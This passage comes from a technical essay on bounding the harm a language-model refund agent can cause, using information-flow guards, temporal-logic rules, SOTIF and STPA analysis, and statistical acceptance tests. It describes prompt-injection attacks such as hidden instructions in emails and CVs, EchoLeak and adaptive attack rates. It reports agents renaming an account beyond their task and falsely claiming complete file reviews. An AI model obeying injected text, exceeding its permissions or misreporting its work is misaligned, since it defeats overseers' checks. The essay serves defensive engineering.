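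*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES labels each piece of data with its possible sources and permitted readers, and combines the labels when it combines the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both. FIDES requires trusted data for any action with serious consequences, and allows a message to go only to people who may read everything in it.

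FIDES can also let a small amount of untrusted information influence a decision. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar entry. FIDES stores the emails in a variable that the planning model can't read. An isolated model reads them and may answer only yes or no. The planning model receives that single bit and decides whether to create the entry. The isolated model extracts the details into another variable.

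The refund agent could use the same design. An isolated model would read the email and report whether the item arrived damaged. Instructions hidden in the email would never reach the model that plans the tool calls. They could still change the isolated model's answer from no to yes, and one wrong answer could cost the shop up to $200.

To test FIDES, Costa and colleagues paired every AgentDojo task with every attack in the same setting. Against a basic GPT-4o agent with no policies, 152 attacks succeeded. With policies on, no attack achieved a result the policies forbid. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed without an attack.

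| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completes many of the tasks that the policies stop a basic agent from completing, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o often misused the variables. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Current models are much stronger, so a system built today would probably complete more tasks.

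The security result also needs some caution. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, whereas a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from. The tests also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers. The proof covers only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still be able to infer something about the secret data that influenced those calls.

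Labels also have to stay attached to values when one agent passes work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL's interpreter so that a value from a tool keeps its history when another agent receives it. The design supports nontrivial policies across several agents, but the evaluation used only a trivial one, so it doesn't show how many tasks a nontrivial policy would block.

### Rules about whole sequences

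Temporal logic can express requirements about the order of actions, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic in RoboGuard, a guard for robots that follow plans written by a language model.

Suppose someone tricks the planning model into looking for a person and driving into them. The robot's map shows no people at first, so the plan begins with harmless exploration, which the guard allows. The robot then finds a person in region 2 and adds them to the map. A second language model, which never sees the user's request, applies general safety rules to the new map and writes a specific one:

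always not goto(region 2)

A conventional algorithm turns this rule into a state machine and runs the proposed plan through it. The plan enters region 2, so the guard replaces it with one that obeys the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the written rules, whatever the planning model proposes.

Tests of RoboGuard covered seven harmful behaviours, each phrased in ten ways, in three types of simulated environment, which gave 210 trials per attack. The strongest attack on the unguarded robot succeeded in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. An attacker who could see the guard's internal state succeeded in 5.2%. The robot completed all the safe tasks with or without the guard. A physical robot carried out none of 35 harmful requests, but by the zero-failure rule the true rate could be about 8%. It could be even higher because the requests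 were variations on seven behaviours and so not independent.

Since the algorithm always enforces the written rules, the remaining failures came from rules that were missing or wrong. In some trials, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The measured failure rate is therefore essentially that model's error rate. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed its step-by-step reasoning, the attack success rate in the office setting rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. It cannot protect a person missing from the map, just as a verified braking rule cannot protect an undetected pedestrian.

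Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT uses temporal logic to check the programs that CaMeL's privileged model writes. It can require that something eventually happens, which a check on single tool calls can't do. In a simulated security team, one rule required the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opened. The shop could similarly require the agent to pay, refuse or forward every claim before it finishes.

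CaMeLoT converts the program into a state machine and uses a model checker to examine every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample, which the language model uses to repair the program. To keep the machine finite, CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe variants of a safe plan for the security team. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen most of the rules because CaMeL can't express them, so the result illustrates the difference between the two systems but not how often that difference matters in practice.

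### Answers that a small program can check

Sometimes a model can supply a certificate, extra output that makes its answer easy to check. Suppose a customer emails to return two items from different orders, one bought at a 10% discount. The model proposes a refund of $63.50 and attaches a list: $40 less 10% for the first item, and $27.50 for the second. The guard, a short program, looks up both prices and the discount in the order database, recalculates $36 and $27.50, and adds them. If the total differs from the model's figure, the guard blocks the refund. It guarantees that the amount is correct for the items listed, without having to work out from the email which items the customer means.

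Formal proofs, such as those Claude wrote for software libraries, are certificates too. Nikolaou and colleagues measured how often language models produce formal output that passes an automatic check. Four models translated the requests in AgentDojo's 97 tasks into temporal-logic rules, and a checker tested whether each rule was well formed and used only names that existed. GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid rules for 12 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 96. When Haiku instead filled in fixed templates and conventional code wrote the rules, the rules for all 97 tasks passed.

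But a well-formed rule can still be wrong. Haiku's templates named exactly the actions a task required in 85 of the 97 tasks, or 88 after allowing for actions needed only under some condition. The checker couldn't detect the errors in the rest because it had no formal statement of what the user wanted. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that fault tolerance in general needs well-defined requirements so that a system can recognise an error. For the same reason, no certificate can establish that the lamp arrived broken. Even if the customer attaches a photograph, someone or something has to interpret it.

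### Who writes the rules

The shop's engineers could write the refund guard's rules by hand or have a language model translate the returns policy into code. Suppose the policy allows returns "within 30 days", meaning 30 days from delivery, but the model writes code that counts from the order date. A customer who orders a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 12 March and complains on 5 April is within the limit, because only 24 days have passed since delivery. The guard refuses the refund because 35 days have passed since the order. It enforces its rule correctly, and any proof about its code remains valid, but the language model, a learned component, made an error when it translated the policy.

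Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules from a few examples. The rules caught 87% of risky programs in tests of a coding agent and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. The paper reports that they stopped 95.56% of risky cases for the household robot, but it also calls this figure precision and gives a recall of 70.96%, so it is unclear what share of hazards they missed. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the system files named in the examples, while one that banned all pouring, even to water a plant, was among those that were too broad.

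How engineers can bound their trust in this translation depends on when it happens. If a model translates the returns policy once, people can read the result and test it on past claims before the guard uses it. The safety argument then relies on the reviewers instead of the model. If a model writes new rules for each request, as in RoboGuard, people can't review them all in time, so engineers have to measure how often the rules are wrong.

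The rule-writing model's error rate can't be multiplied by the planning model's, because an ambiguous request may mislead both. Under attack, the planning model may fail almost every time, which leaves the rule-writing model's error rate as the only probabilistic bound.

Engineers can limit the damage by placing the model's rules inside fixed ones. Progent supports this with permanent policies that take priority over the model's, so the model can't permit a call that a permanent policy forbids. The shop could write its four trusted-data conditions as permanent policies and let a model add narrower rules for each email, such as permitting a refund only on the order the customer mentions. If the model's rule is too loose, the shop can lose at most $200 on an order and $20,000 in a day. If the rule is too strict, a customer who is owed a refund doesn't get one, and the fixed limits don't prevent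 that.

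## Triggering-condition analysis applied to a language model component

The refund guard still depends on the language model's reading of an email to establish that an item arrived damaged. Engineers can use the SOTIF steps to find out when and how often that reading is wrong. ISO wrote the steps for road vehicles, but a triggering condition can activate an insufficiency in a component that reads emails as well as in one that reads camera images.

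### From function to hazardous outputs

The analysis starts with the intended function and its domain. The refund agent answers customers who write about an item from a recent order. It may issue a refund if the item arrived damaged, and it passes every other request to staff. Its domain is emails written mainly in English about orders in the shop's database.

HAZOP guide words help engineers list the hazardous outputs. "No" suggests a refund that the shop owes but the agent doesn't issue, "more" suggests one that is too large, and "other than" suggests one on the wrong order. The agent also writes replies that the refund guard doesn't check, and these could promise a refund that the guard then blocks or tell one customer about another's order. Each of these hazards needs its own limit. The calculations below cover only wrong refunds, which the shop pays but doesn't owe.

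The next step is to identify insufficiencies in the specification and in the model's performance. If the returns policy doesn't cover an intact lamp in a crushed box, even a model that interprets the policy perfectly can't apply it correctly to that case. Performance can also be insufficient in several ways. The model may add a fact, such as damage the customer never mentioned. It may fail to apply a constraint, such as the rule that a customer who has accepted a replacement gets no refund. It may also treat data as instructions. If a customer forwards a courier's note that ends "please refund in full", the model may follow that instruction. If someone planted the sentence, it is a security problem outside SOTIF's scope.

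### Triggers and the guard's response

The table lists conditions that could activate these insufficiencies, with a wrong output for each and the response of the guard described earlier.

| Trigger | Example of a wrong output | Guard's response |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The customer writes "it wasn't damaged, I just don't like it", and the model reports damage | Approves the refund |
| Long thread | The customer accepted a replacement six messages ago, but the model issues a refund | Approves the refund |
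| Several orders in one email | One of two lamps is broken, and the model refunds the other | Approves the refund, since both orders belong to the customer |
| Mixed languages | A German sentence gives the price as "8,50", and the model requests $850 | Blocks it, since the customer paid less |
| Conflicting records | The customer says the lamp came 20 days ago, but the delivery record shows 34 | Blocks it, since the limit is 30 days |
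| Forwarded message | The email contains a friend's order number, and the model refunds that order | Blocks it, since the order belongs to someone else |
| Repeated request | The customer sends the same claim twice, and the model pays in full twice | Blocks the second refund, since the total exceeds the price paid |

The guard stops the last four errors however often the model makes them, so engineers can focus their tests on the first three. Engineers can also give the guard more trusted data. If the shop records every replacement in the order database, the guard can refuse to refund an order that has already been replaced. No database entry can settle the negation case, because the shop learns whether the lamp was broken only from the email.

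The guard can also block a refund that the shop owes, for example if the courier recorded the delivery two weeks early. A conflict between records is therefore a good reason to send the case to staff.

### Hazards outside the model

A list of triggers for the language model leaves out the people and other software around it, which system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also examines. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024), a talk from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, applies STPA to a system that would answer questions about military planning orders, each of which can exceed 100 pages. One component searches the documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The loss to prevent is a planning decision based on false information.

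The analysis produced 17 unsafe actions. Only four are failures of the language model itself: an answer that is false, late or missing, or that contains information the model should not share. The others include a search that misses a relevant passage and a person who doesn't check the answer. Schulker compared the 17 actions with the available ways of measuring language models, and found that the research literature didn't help to measure security risks. Benchmarks such as AgentDojo have since made some of those risks measurable.

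STPA usually takes experts a long time, which discourages its use on ordinary software. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to do much of the analysis of a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They designed controls for only three of the 50, so people still had to decide which hazards mattered. One unsafe action they found was upgrading the language model without checking how the new version works with the rest of the system. The refund agent has the same weakness, which a list of difficult emails would not reveal.

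STPA can also supply rules for a guard. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) analysed an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room and mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. This happens without an attack, and with every tool working as designed. From the loss of privacy they derived a requirement, and then a rule, enforceable in code, that an email must exclude any data that is private to people other than its recipient. They used a formal model of the agent to search automatically through all sequences up to a fixed length, and found a leak without such rules but none with them. They had not yet built software to enforce the rules on a real agent.

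A language model that helps with the analysis is itself a learned component. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and identifies hazards such as unlogged model calls and a report released with unresolved errors. For the shop, the simplest protection is to treat the tool's list as suggestions and never as evidence of completeness.

### Searching for more triggers

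Engineers can look for triggers by changing one feature of an email and checking the model's answer. Adding "not" to a report of damage should change the answer, but translating one sentence into Spanish should not. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes a more general test called AA-Symmetry in its Decision Index. It checks whether a model's decision holds when the options are reordered or reworded, or when the question is negated.

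Language models can also generate test scenarios in bulk. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), human experts wrote seven complete scenarios for each family of risks to agents. A language model expanded these into 100 candidates for each of 16 risk subcategories, and filtering left 67 in each, for a total of 1,072. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) is closer to SOTIF. It tests a navigation system in simulated layouts with triggers such as clutter or narrow passages. When the system breaks a safety limit, the framework logs the layout as an Area 3 (unknown and hazardous) scenario.

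Generated scenarios can reveal a trigger, but they can't show how often it occurs. A test set with 67 scenarios in every subcategory has a different mix from a shop's inbox, so engineers can't estimate the shop's losses from the test failure rate and need real emails instead.

### The acceptance criterion and the test

Where ISO started from the collisions that people already accept, the shop can start from a tolerable loss. Suppose it now receives 1,000 requests a day, mostly about cheap items, so that genuine refunds stay well below the guard's daily limit of $20,000. It is willing to lose $200 a day to wrong refunds, and the guard limits each one to $200. The tolerable rate is then

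$200 / (1,000 × $200) = 1 in 1,000 requests

To test the agent against this criterion, engineers draw 3,000 past emails at random, run the agent and its guard on each, and have staff decide whether the shop owed the refund. If no wrong refund occurs, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. The expected loss is therefore at most

1,000 × 0.001 × $200 = $200 a day

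A single wrong refund in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000 and the loss to about $316 a day, so the agent would fail the criterion. Engineers might then rewrite the model's instructions to correct the error. They would need 3,000 new emails for the next test, because success on emails they had used to improve the agent is weak evidence of how it performs on others.

If future emails stop resembling the tested ones, this bound fails, but the guard's daily limit still caps the loss at $20,000.

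### A bad group behind a good average

Suppose 1% of emails concern several orders at once, and the agent pays a wrong refund on 5% of these and makes no errors on the rest. The overall error rate is one in 2,000, which meets the criterion, and the expected loss is at most $100 a day. A test of 3,000 emails includes about 30 that concern several orders and has a 22% chance of showing no errors.

The shop then starts splitting large purchases into separate orders, and the share of hard emails rises from 1% to 10%. The agent now pays about five wrong refunds a day, which can cost $1,000, although neither the model nor the guard has changed. The test did not reveal this risk because 30 trials without an error can only bound the error rate on hard emails at about 10%.

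To show a rate of one in 1,000 for that group alone, the shop would need 3,000 emails about several orders, which would take 300 days to collect at the original ten a day. The shop could instead narrow the agent's domain by sending these emails to staff. Conventional code can find most of them by checking whether the customer has more than one recent order. This check will also send staff some easy emails, but the agent no longer needs to be reliable on the hard ones.

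The same problem arises inside a single tool call. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues note in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) that text from an outside email may properly influence the body of a reply but should never determine which account receives a payment. In their tests, about 12% of all fields determined where an action goes. A 1% limit on violations across all fields would therefore allow violations in up to about 8% (1% / 0.12) of these fields, which matter most.

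Rahman and colleagues set a separate limit for each type of field. With a 1% limit on the target fields, violations stayed between 0.0% and 0.3% for six models, but the models could do little legitimate work, with utility scores of only 9% to 15%. The detector in this comparison had access to the attacker's text, which a real one would not have. A 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration examples, but passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in the data, so the researchers had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields. For the refund agent, the guard looks up the receiving account itself, which avoids the statistical problem for that field.

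### Evidence from driving models

Two studies from 2026 apply similar reasoning to cars. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces both a planned path and a written explanation. The noise limits differed by manoeuvre, and the model tolerated more noise at stop signals than when keeping its lane. But when noise or another disturbance changed the model's explanation, the path error fell into the two most severe groups in 11.8% of cases at stop signals, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. A limit on how often a model fails can therefore be loosest for the manoeuvre where its failures are largest. The study measured severity by the distance between the planned paths and has no data on collisions.

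The path moved by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. The number of words that changed made almost no difference. Engineers could look for a similar relationship in the refund agent by rewording an email slightly and comparing the model's stated reasons, though nobody has shown that it holds for refunds.

In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) propose a test that a vision-language model should pass before a car maker uses it. Such models answer questions about images. The team gave three models 1,000 street images and a fixed list of objects to report, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. Conventional code then compared each answer with human annotators' labels, allowing for synonyms, so the test is repeatable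 and does not rely on another language model as judge.

All the images came from daytime driving in Boston, so the result can't qualify a model for night driving or for another city. Similarly, a shop that tested its agent only on short emails couldn't qualify it for long ones. The fixed list is still worth copying. If the refund model must answer "damaged", "not damaged" or "unclear", code can score thousands of its answers against the staff's labels.

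### One model, one setting

A measured error rate applies to one model in one configuration. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, shows how much models differ. It lets a model decline to answer, and the model's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly, but one has a hallucination rate of 10% and the other 50%. They then give wrong answers to 4% and 20% of all questions, respectively.

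A more capable model is not necessarily more cautious. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 67% of answers correct at maximum effort and 66% at a lower setting. A very small model had the lowest guessing rate, 1%, but it probably declined to answer almost everything. Guessing rates can also differ between versions of the same model, and Artificial Analysis measured 17% and 22% for two releases of Grok 4.20. Scores also depend on the choice of questions. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed.

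Safety behaviour also varies by subject. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) lists 129 risks for language models that assist drivers, with an unsafe request for each. Claude 3 Haiku refused 86% of the requests about societal risks but only 40% of those about ethical risks. Gemma 2 9B refused 29% and 50%, so which model refused more often depended on the subject. These are old models, and the study used only one request per risk, so it can't show how much the wording matters.

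These rates show that the shop can't apply its one-in-1,000 bound to a new model, or even to a new version or effort setting of the same model, without repeating the test. They don't predict how often the refund agent will invent damage, because reading an email differs from recalling facts.

Car makers face a similar problem with parts they buy. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a procedure in ISO 21448 for a component whose supplier doesn't know which vehicle it will go into. The supplier documents the component's known triggers, the resulting insufficiencies and the assumptions about its use, and the car maker checks those assumptions in its own vehicle. A company that sells language models could do the same, for example by stating the longest email thread it has tested. The shop would start with a better list of triggers,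 but it would still have to run its own 3,000 trials.

### Asking a person when the answer is uncertain

The agent can also reduce wrong refunds by passing uncertain cases to staff. An influential method for deciding when to ask is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed for robots. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one:

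1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labelled examples, sets a threshold and removes every option below it.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score that the correct option received at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task. With a target of 85%, the kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials and its plans were correct in 87%, compared with 62% when it never asked. A weaker model needs more human help but does not lower the success rate. In a test without the physical robot, GPT-3.5 also reached 87% but needed help 86% of the time.

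The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that people answer correctly, and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. The last assumption often failed. Although 87% of the plans were correct, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions. *LBAP* (2024) combines the model's confidence with an estimate of whether the robot can perform the step. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained a small model to leave fewer options above the threshold. With a 95% target, it needed help in 9.7% of steps instead of 12.7%, and it finished 49.8% of missions without help, up from 41.2%. In 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a different layout, it still succeeded 98.1% of the time, although the conformal guarantee no longer applied. In *CovNav* (2026), a navigating robot that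 is uncertain switches from a quick answer to slower reasoning instead of asking a person.

The refund agent could use KnowNo's method with "damaged", "not damaged" and "unclear" as the options, and pay only when "damaged" is the sole option left. With 99.9% coverage, the correct answer would be missing for at most one email in 1,000 on average, which matches the shop's criterion. Calibrating for this coverage takes at least 999 labelled emails. But *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to the combined answer of several debating models, points out that a single remaining option can still be wrong in a particular case. If the model confidently misreads "it wasn't damaged" as a report of damage, the agent will pay without asking anyone.

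How much work this leaves for staff depends on whether the model is uncertain in the cases it gets wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The study used some cases to set a rule for which answers a clinician should review, then tested that rule on other cases. GPT-5.4 alone was correct in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A shop that chose between the two by accuracy alone could give its staff about a third more work. The 76% target is far below what the refund agent needs, so the study is better evidence for the procedure than for high reliability.

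### Monitoring after release

Every request leaves an email, a tool call and a payment record, so staff can check a refund the next day. If they review 30 randomly chosen requests each day, they will have a new sample of 3,000 after 100 days and can renew the bound. They should also track how common each trigger is, such as long threads or emails about several orders, and count its errors separately. In the example above, staff would see emails about several orders rise from ten a day to 100 before the extra losses added up.

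The rate at which the guard blocks calls is another indicator. If it normally blocks five calls in 1,000 and that rises to 20 after a model update, the new version is making more errors of the kind the guard can detect. It may also be making more errors that the guard can't detect, so the shop should return to the old version until it has repeated the test. This works only if the log records the model version and settings for every call.

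### Tasks that suit the analysis

The steps from function to triggers need little change for a language model, and the guard's conditions show which triggers to test most. Monitoring is easier than in a car, because staff can reread an email but can't reconstruct everything a camera missed. The acceptance test depends more on the task. It works for refunds because the shop has thousands of similar requests, staff can usually agree on the right answer, and the guard limits the cost of each mistake. Sorting invoices or checking records against a fixed rule can also meet these three requirements.

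A general office assistant's past requests are usually a poor guide to its future ones. It may book a flight one day and edit a contract the next, so 3,000 past requests may include only a few like tomorrow's. Doshi and colleagues focus on narrow agents because developers struggle to write precise safety requirements for agents with a very wide scope. A company can still apply triggering-condition analysis to a general assistant by dividing its work among separate agents, each with its own tools, domain and tests, and leaving to people the tasks that don't fit any of them.

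## Where the argument breaks for language model agents

The shop has two bounds on what its refund agent can cost. Its tests limit the expected loss to $200 a day, and the guard limits the loss on any day to $20,000. The arguments for such bounds rest on six premises:

1. Future inputs resemble the tested ones.
2. Engineers can state the range of situations the system will meet.
3. The guard has the facts its rules need.
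4. The rules describe the harm.
5. Components that check one another fail independently.
6. The deployed component is the one that engineers tested.

All six can fail for a language model agent, and several of them also fail for cars.

### Attackers choose the inputs

Suppose someone posts a wording online that makes the model report damage in 60% of the emails that use it, and 100 customers with recent orders copy it on the same day. If each asks for $200, the shop can expect to lose $12,000, which is 60 times the limit its tests supported. The tests were done correctly, but their 3,000 emails came from customers who weren't trying to fool the model, so the measured rate applies only to customers like them.

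Conventional software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers solved it by fixing the structure of each command before adding the data, so that the database can never execute the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so a line hidden in a job applicant's CV can work as an instruction to approve the CV. The article concludes that some risk will always remain, and that a system that can't tolerate this risk may not be a good use for a language model.

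*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The vulnerability, EchoLeak, became public in 2025 and now has a patch. The paper doesn't report a theft of data.

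Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust so far on an external benchmark of these attacks. By the zero-failure rule, 129 scenarios without a successful attack would put the true rate below 2.3%. But the rule applies only if future attacks are drawn from the same mix as the tested ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for attacks outside that mix.

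Attackers can also keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for an older model, Opus 4.5. Attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would be 38% and over 99%. The measured rates rise more slowly, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An engineer could not have predicted them from the single-attempt rate alone.

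*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the published defences it tested, although the original papers had reported rates near zero. A claim of robustness therefore has to state what kind of attacker it covers. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist prompt injection, claims robustness only against attacks chosen without knowledge of the defended model. It also tested an automated adaptive attacker, which made no progress in most cases, but it warns that this failure is not evidence of robustness because a better attacker might succeed.

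The best reply is that limits which hold for every output don't depend on the attacker. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could gain direct access to the agent's tools. With the refund agent's tools, that attacker could take at most the $20,000 a day that the guard allows. The copied wording in the example costs the shop far more than its tests suggested, but it can't push refunds above that limit.

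Experiments with conventional checks support this reply, though they are few. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a check in ordinary application code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks by a program that learned from its failures. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, the guard that gives each task its own list of permitted calls. It cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the guard in mind did no better, at 2.6%. Because they used one small model and one pattern of attack, they say only that the result is consistent with such guards being harder to defeat.

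Cars face attackers too, and SOTIF leaves them to security standards. But someone who paints a misleading picture on a road has to go there, and affects only the cars that pass it. An email is easy to send and reword, and a wording that works on one agent may work on every agent that uses the same model. An agent can also obey instructions hidden in its input, which an ordinary object detector can't do because it only locates and labels objects.

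### Tasks without a closed list of situations

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify its possible harms and work out how dependable it has to be. They contrast such systems with agents that can do almost anything a person does at a computer. For these agents, correctness is hard to specify and check, and people often judge it by the standard "I know it when I see it". Some of the harm may not involve an error. For example, an agent that competently finds software vulnerabilities is dangerous if it works for the wrong person.

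*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a failure in a simulated software company. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had copied nothing and the account still had the wrong name.

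Nobody attacked this agent, and a list of triggering conditions would probably not have included this case. But a guard with a short list of permitted calls could have blocked the renaming without anyone foreseeing it, because the task didn't require changes to the user directory. Engineers who can't list every situation can often list the actions a task needs. Such a list would not have stopped the agent from writing to the wrong person or from waiting, but those mistakes did much less damage to other people's systems.

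Long tasks make the range of situations even harder to state, because an agent's early mistakes become part of what it reads later. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If the agent never corrects itself, only about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. With a 25% chance of correcting an error at each step, about 64% survive. But about 95% of runs survive a ten-step task without any correction. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why shortening a task can help more than improving the agent's ability to recover.

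Many companies already narrow the task. In a survey of 86 deployed systems that Wang and colleagues cite, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The setting also matters. VentureBeat reports that prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

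A narrow agent can't do the unplanned work that makes a general assistant attractive. Driving has a milder form of this problem. A car constantly meets new situations, but its task stays the same, and its makers can exclude snow or city centres from its operational design domain.

### Facts the guard can't see

The refund guard can't check whether a lamp is broken, just as a braking rule can't respond to a pedestrian the car's perception missed. A further difficulty is that agents sometimes report work they haven't done. Wang and colleagues had a language model examine 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, most of them attempts to answer research questions. In 25 runs, the failure began when an agent stated a fact or result it had never obtained, or passed a made-up value to a tool. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

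Such reports are dangerous when a guard relies on them. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Suppose a company's guard releases new software only after the agent reports that it has reviewed every file. The agent can satisfy this rule with one false sentence. The guard could instead compare the list of changed files with the log of files the agent opened, neither of which the agent can edit. This would catch any changed file that the agent never opened, though it wouldn't show that the review was any good.

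Independent information of this kind often exists. In 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those. In most of the others, the evidence was in an agent's input, and the agent either never mentioned it or acknowledged it and carried on. Wang and colleagues judged that a separate checker reading the unused evidence could have detected 74% of the failures, and that checking beliefs against the outside world could have detected 43%. Nobody reran the tasks with these checks, so we don't know how many failures they would have prevented.

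Engineers also have to decide correctly which sources to trust. Narisetty and colleagues note that systems which label data by its origin usually treat the user's own input as trustworthy, although a user can be tricked into pasting in an attacker's text. The shop could make a similar mistake with its order database. Prices and delivery dates come from the shop's own systems, but the delivery notes contain whatever the customer typed. If engineers label the whole database as trusted, the guard will treat those notes as facts.

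Where no independent record exists, a person can confirm the fact, but only by looking at the original evidence, in this case the email and any photograph. An employee who reads the model's summary, "customer reports a cracked base", and clicks "approve" is relying on the same interpretation as the guard. Even a person who sees the evidence can be wrongly confident. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which the participants felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran routine checks that couldn't reveal them.

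People also have limited time to confirm refunds. If 300 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests lead to a refund and each confirmation takes a minute, confirming them all takes five hours a day. The shop could ask for confirmation only above $50 and give the unconfirmed refunds their own daily limit of $5,000. Wrong refunds of $50 or less would still get through, but they could total at most $5,000 a day instead of using up the whole $20,000.

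This premise fails in much the same way for cars and for agents. The failure is probably easier to fix for agents, because offices keep records of orders, payments and file access, while there are no comparable records of which pedestrians are about to step into the road.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A guard can have every fact it needs and still allow a harmful result, if its rules cover each step but not what the steps produce together. Suppose the refund agent gets two more tools, one that sends replacements and one that gives store credit. Each tool has a sensible rule of its own. The guard allows one replacement per item, up to $20 of credit per order, and refunds up to the price paid. A customer buys a lamp for $180 and writes three emails:

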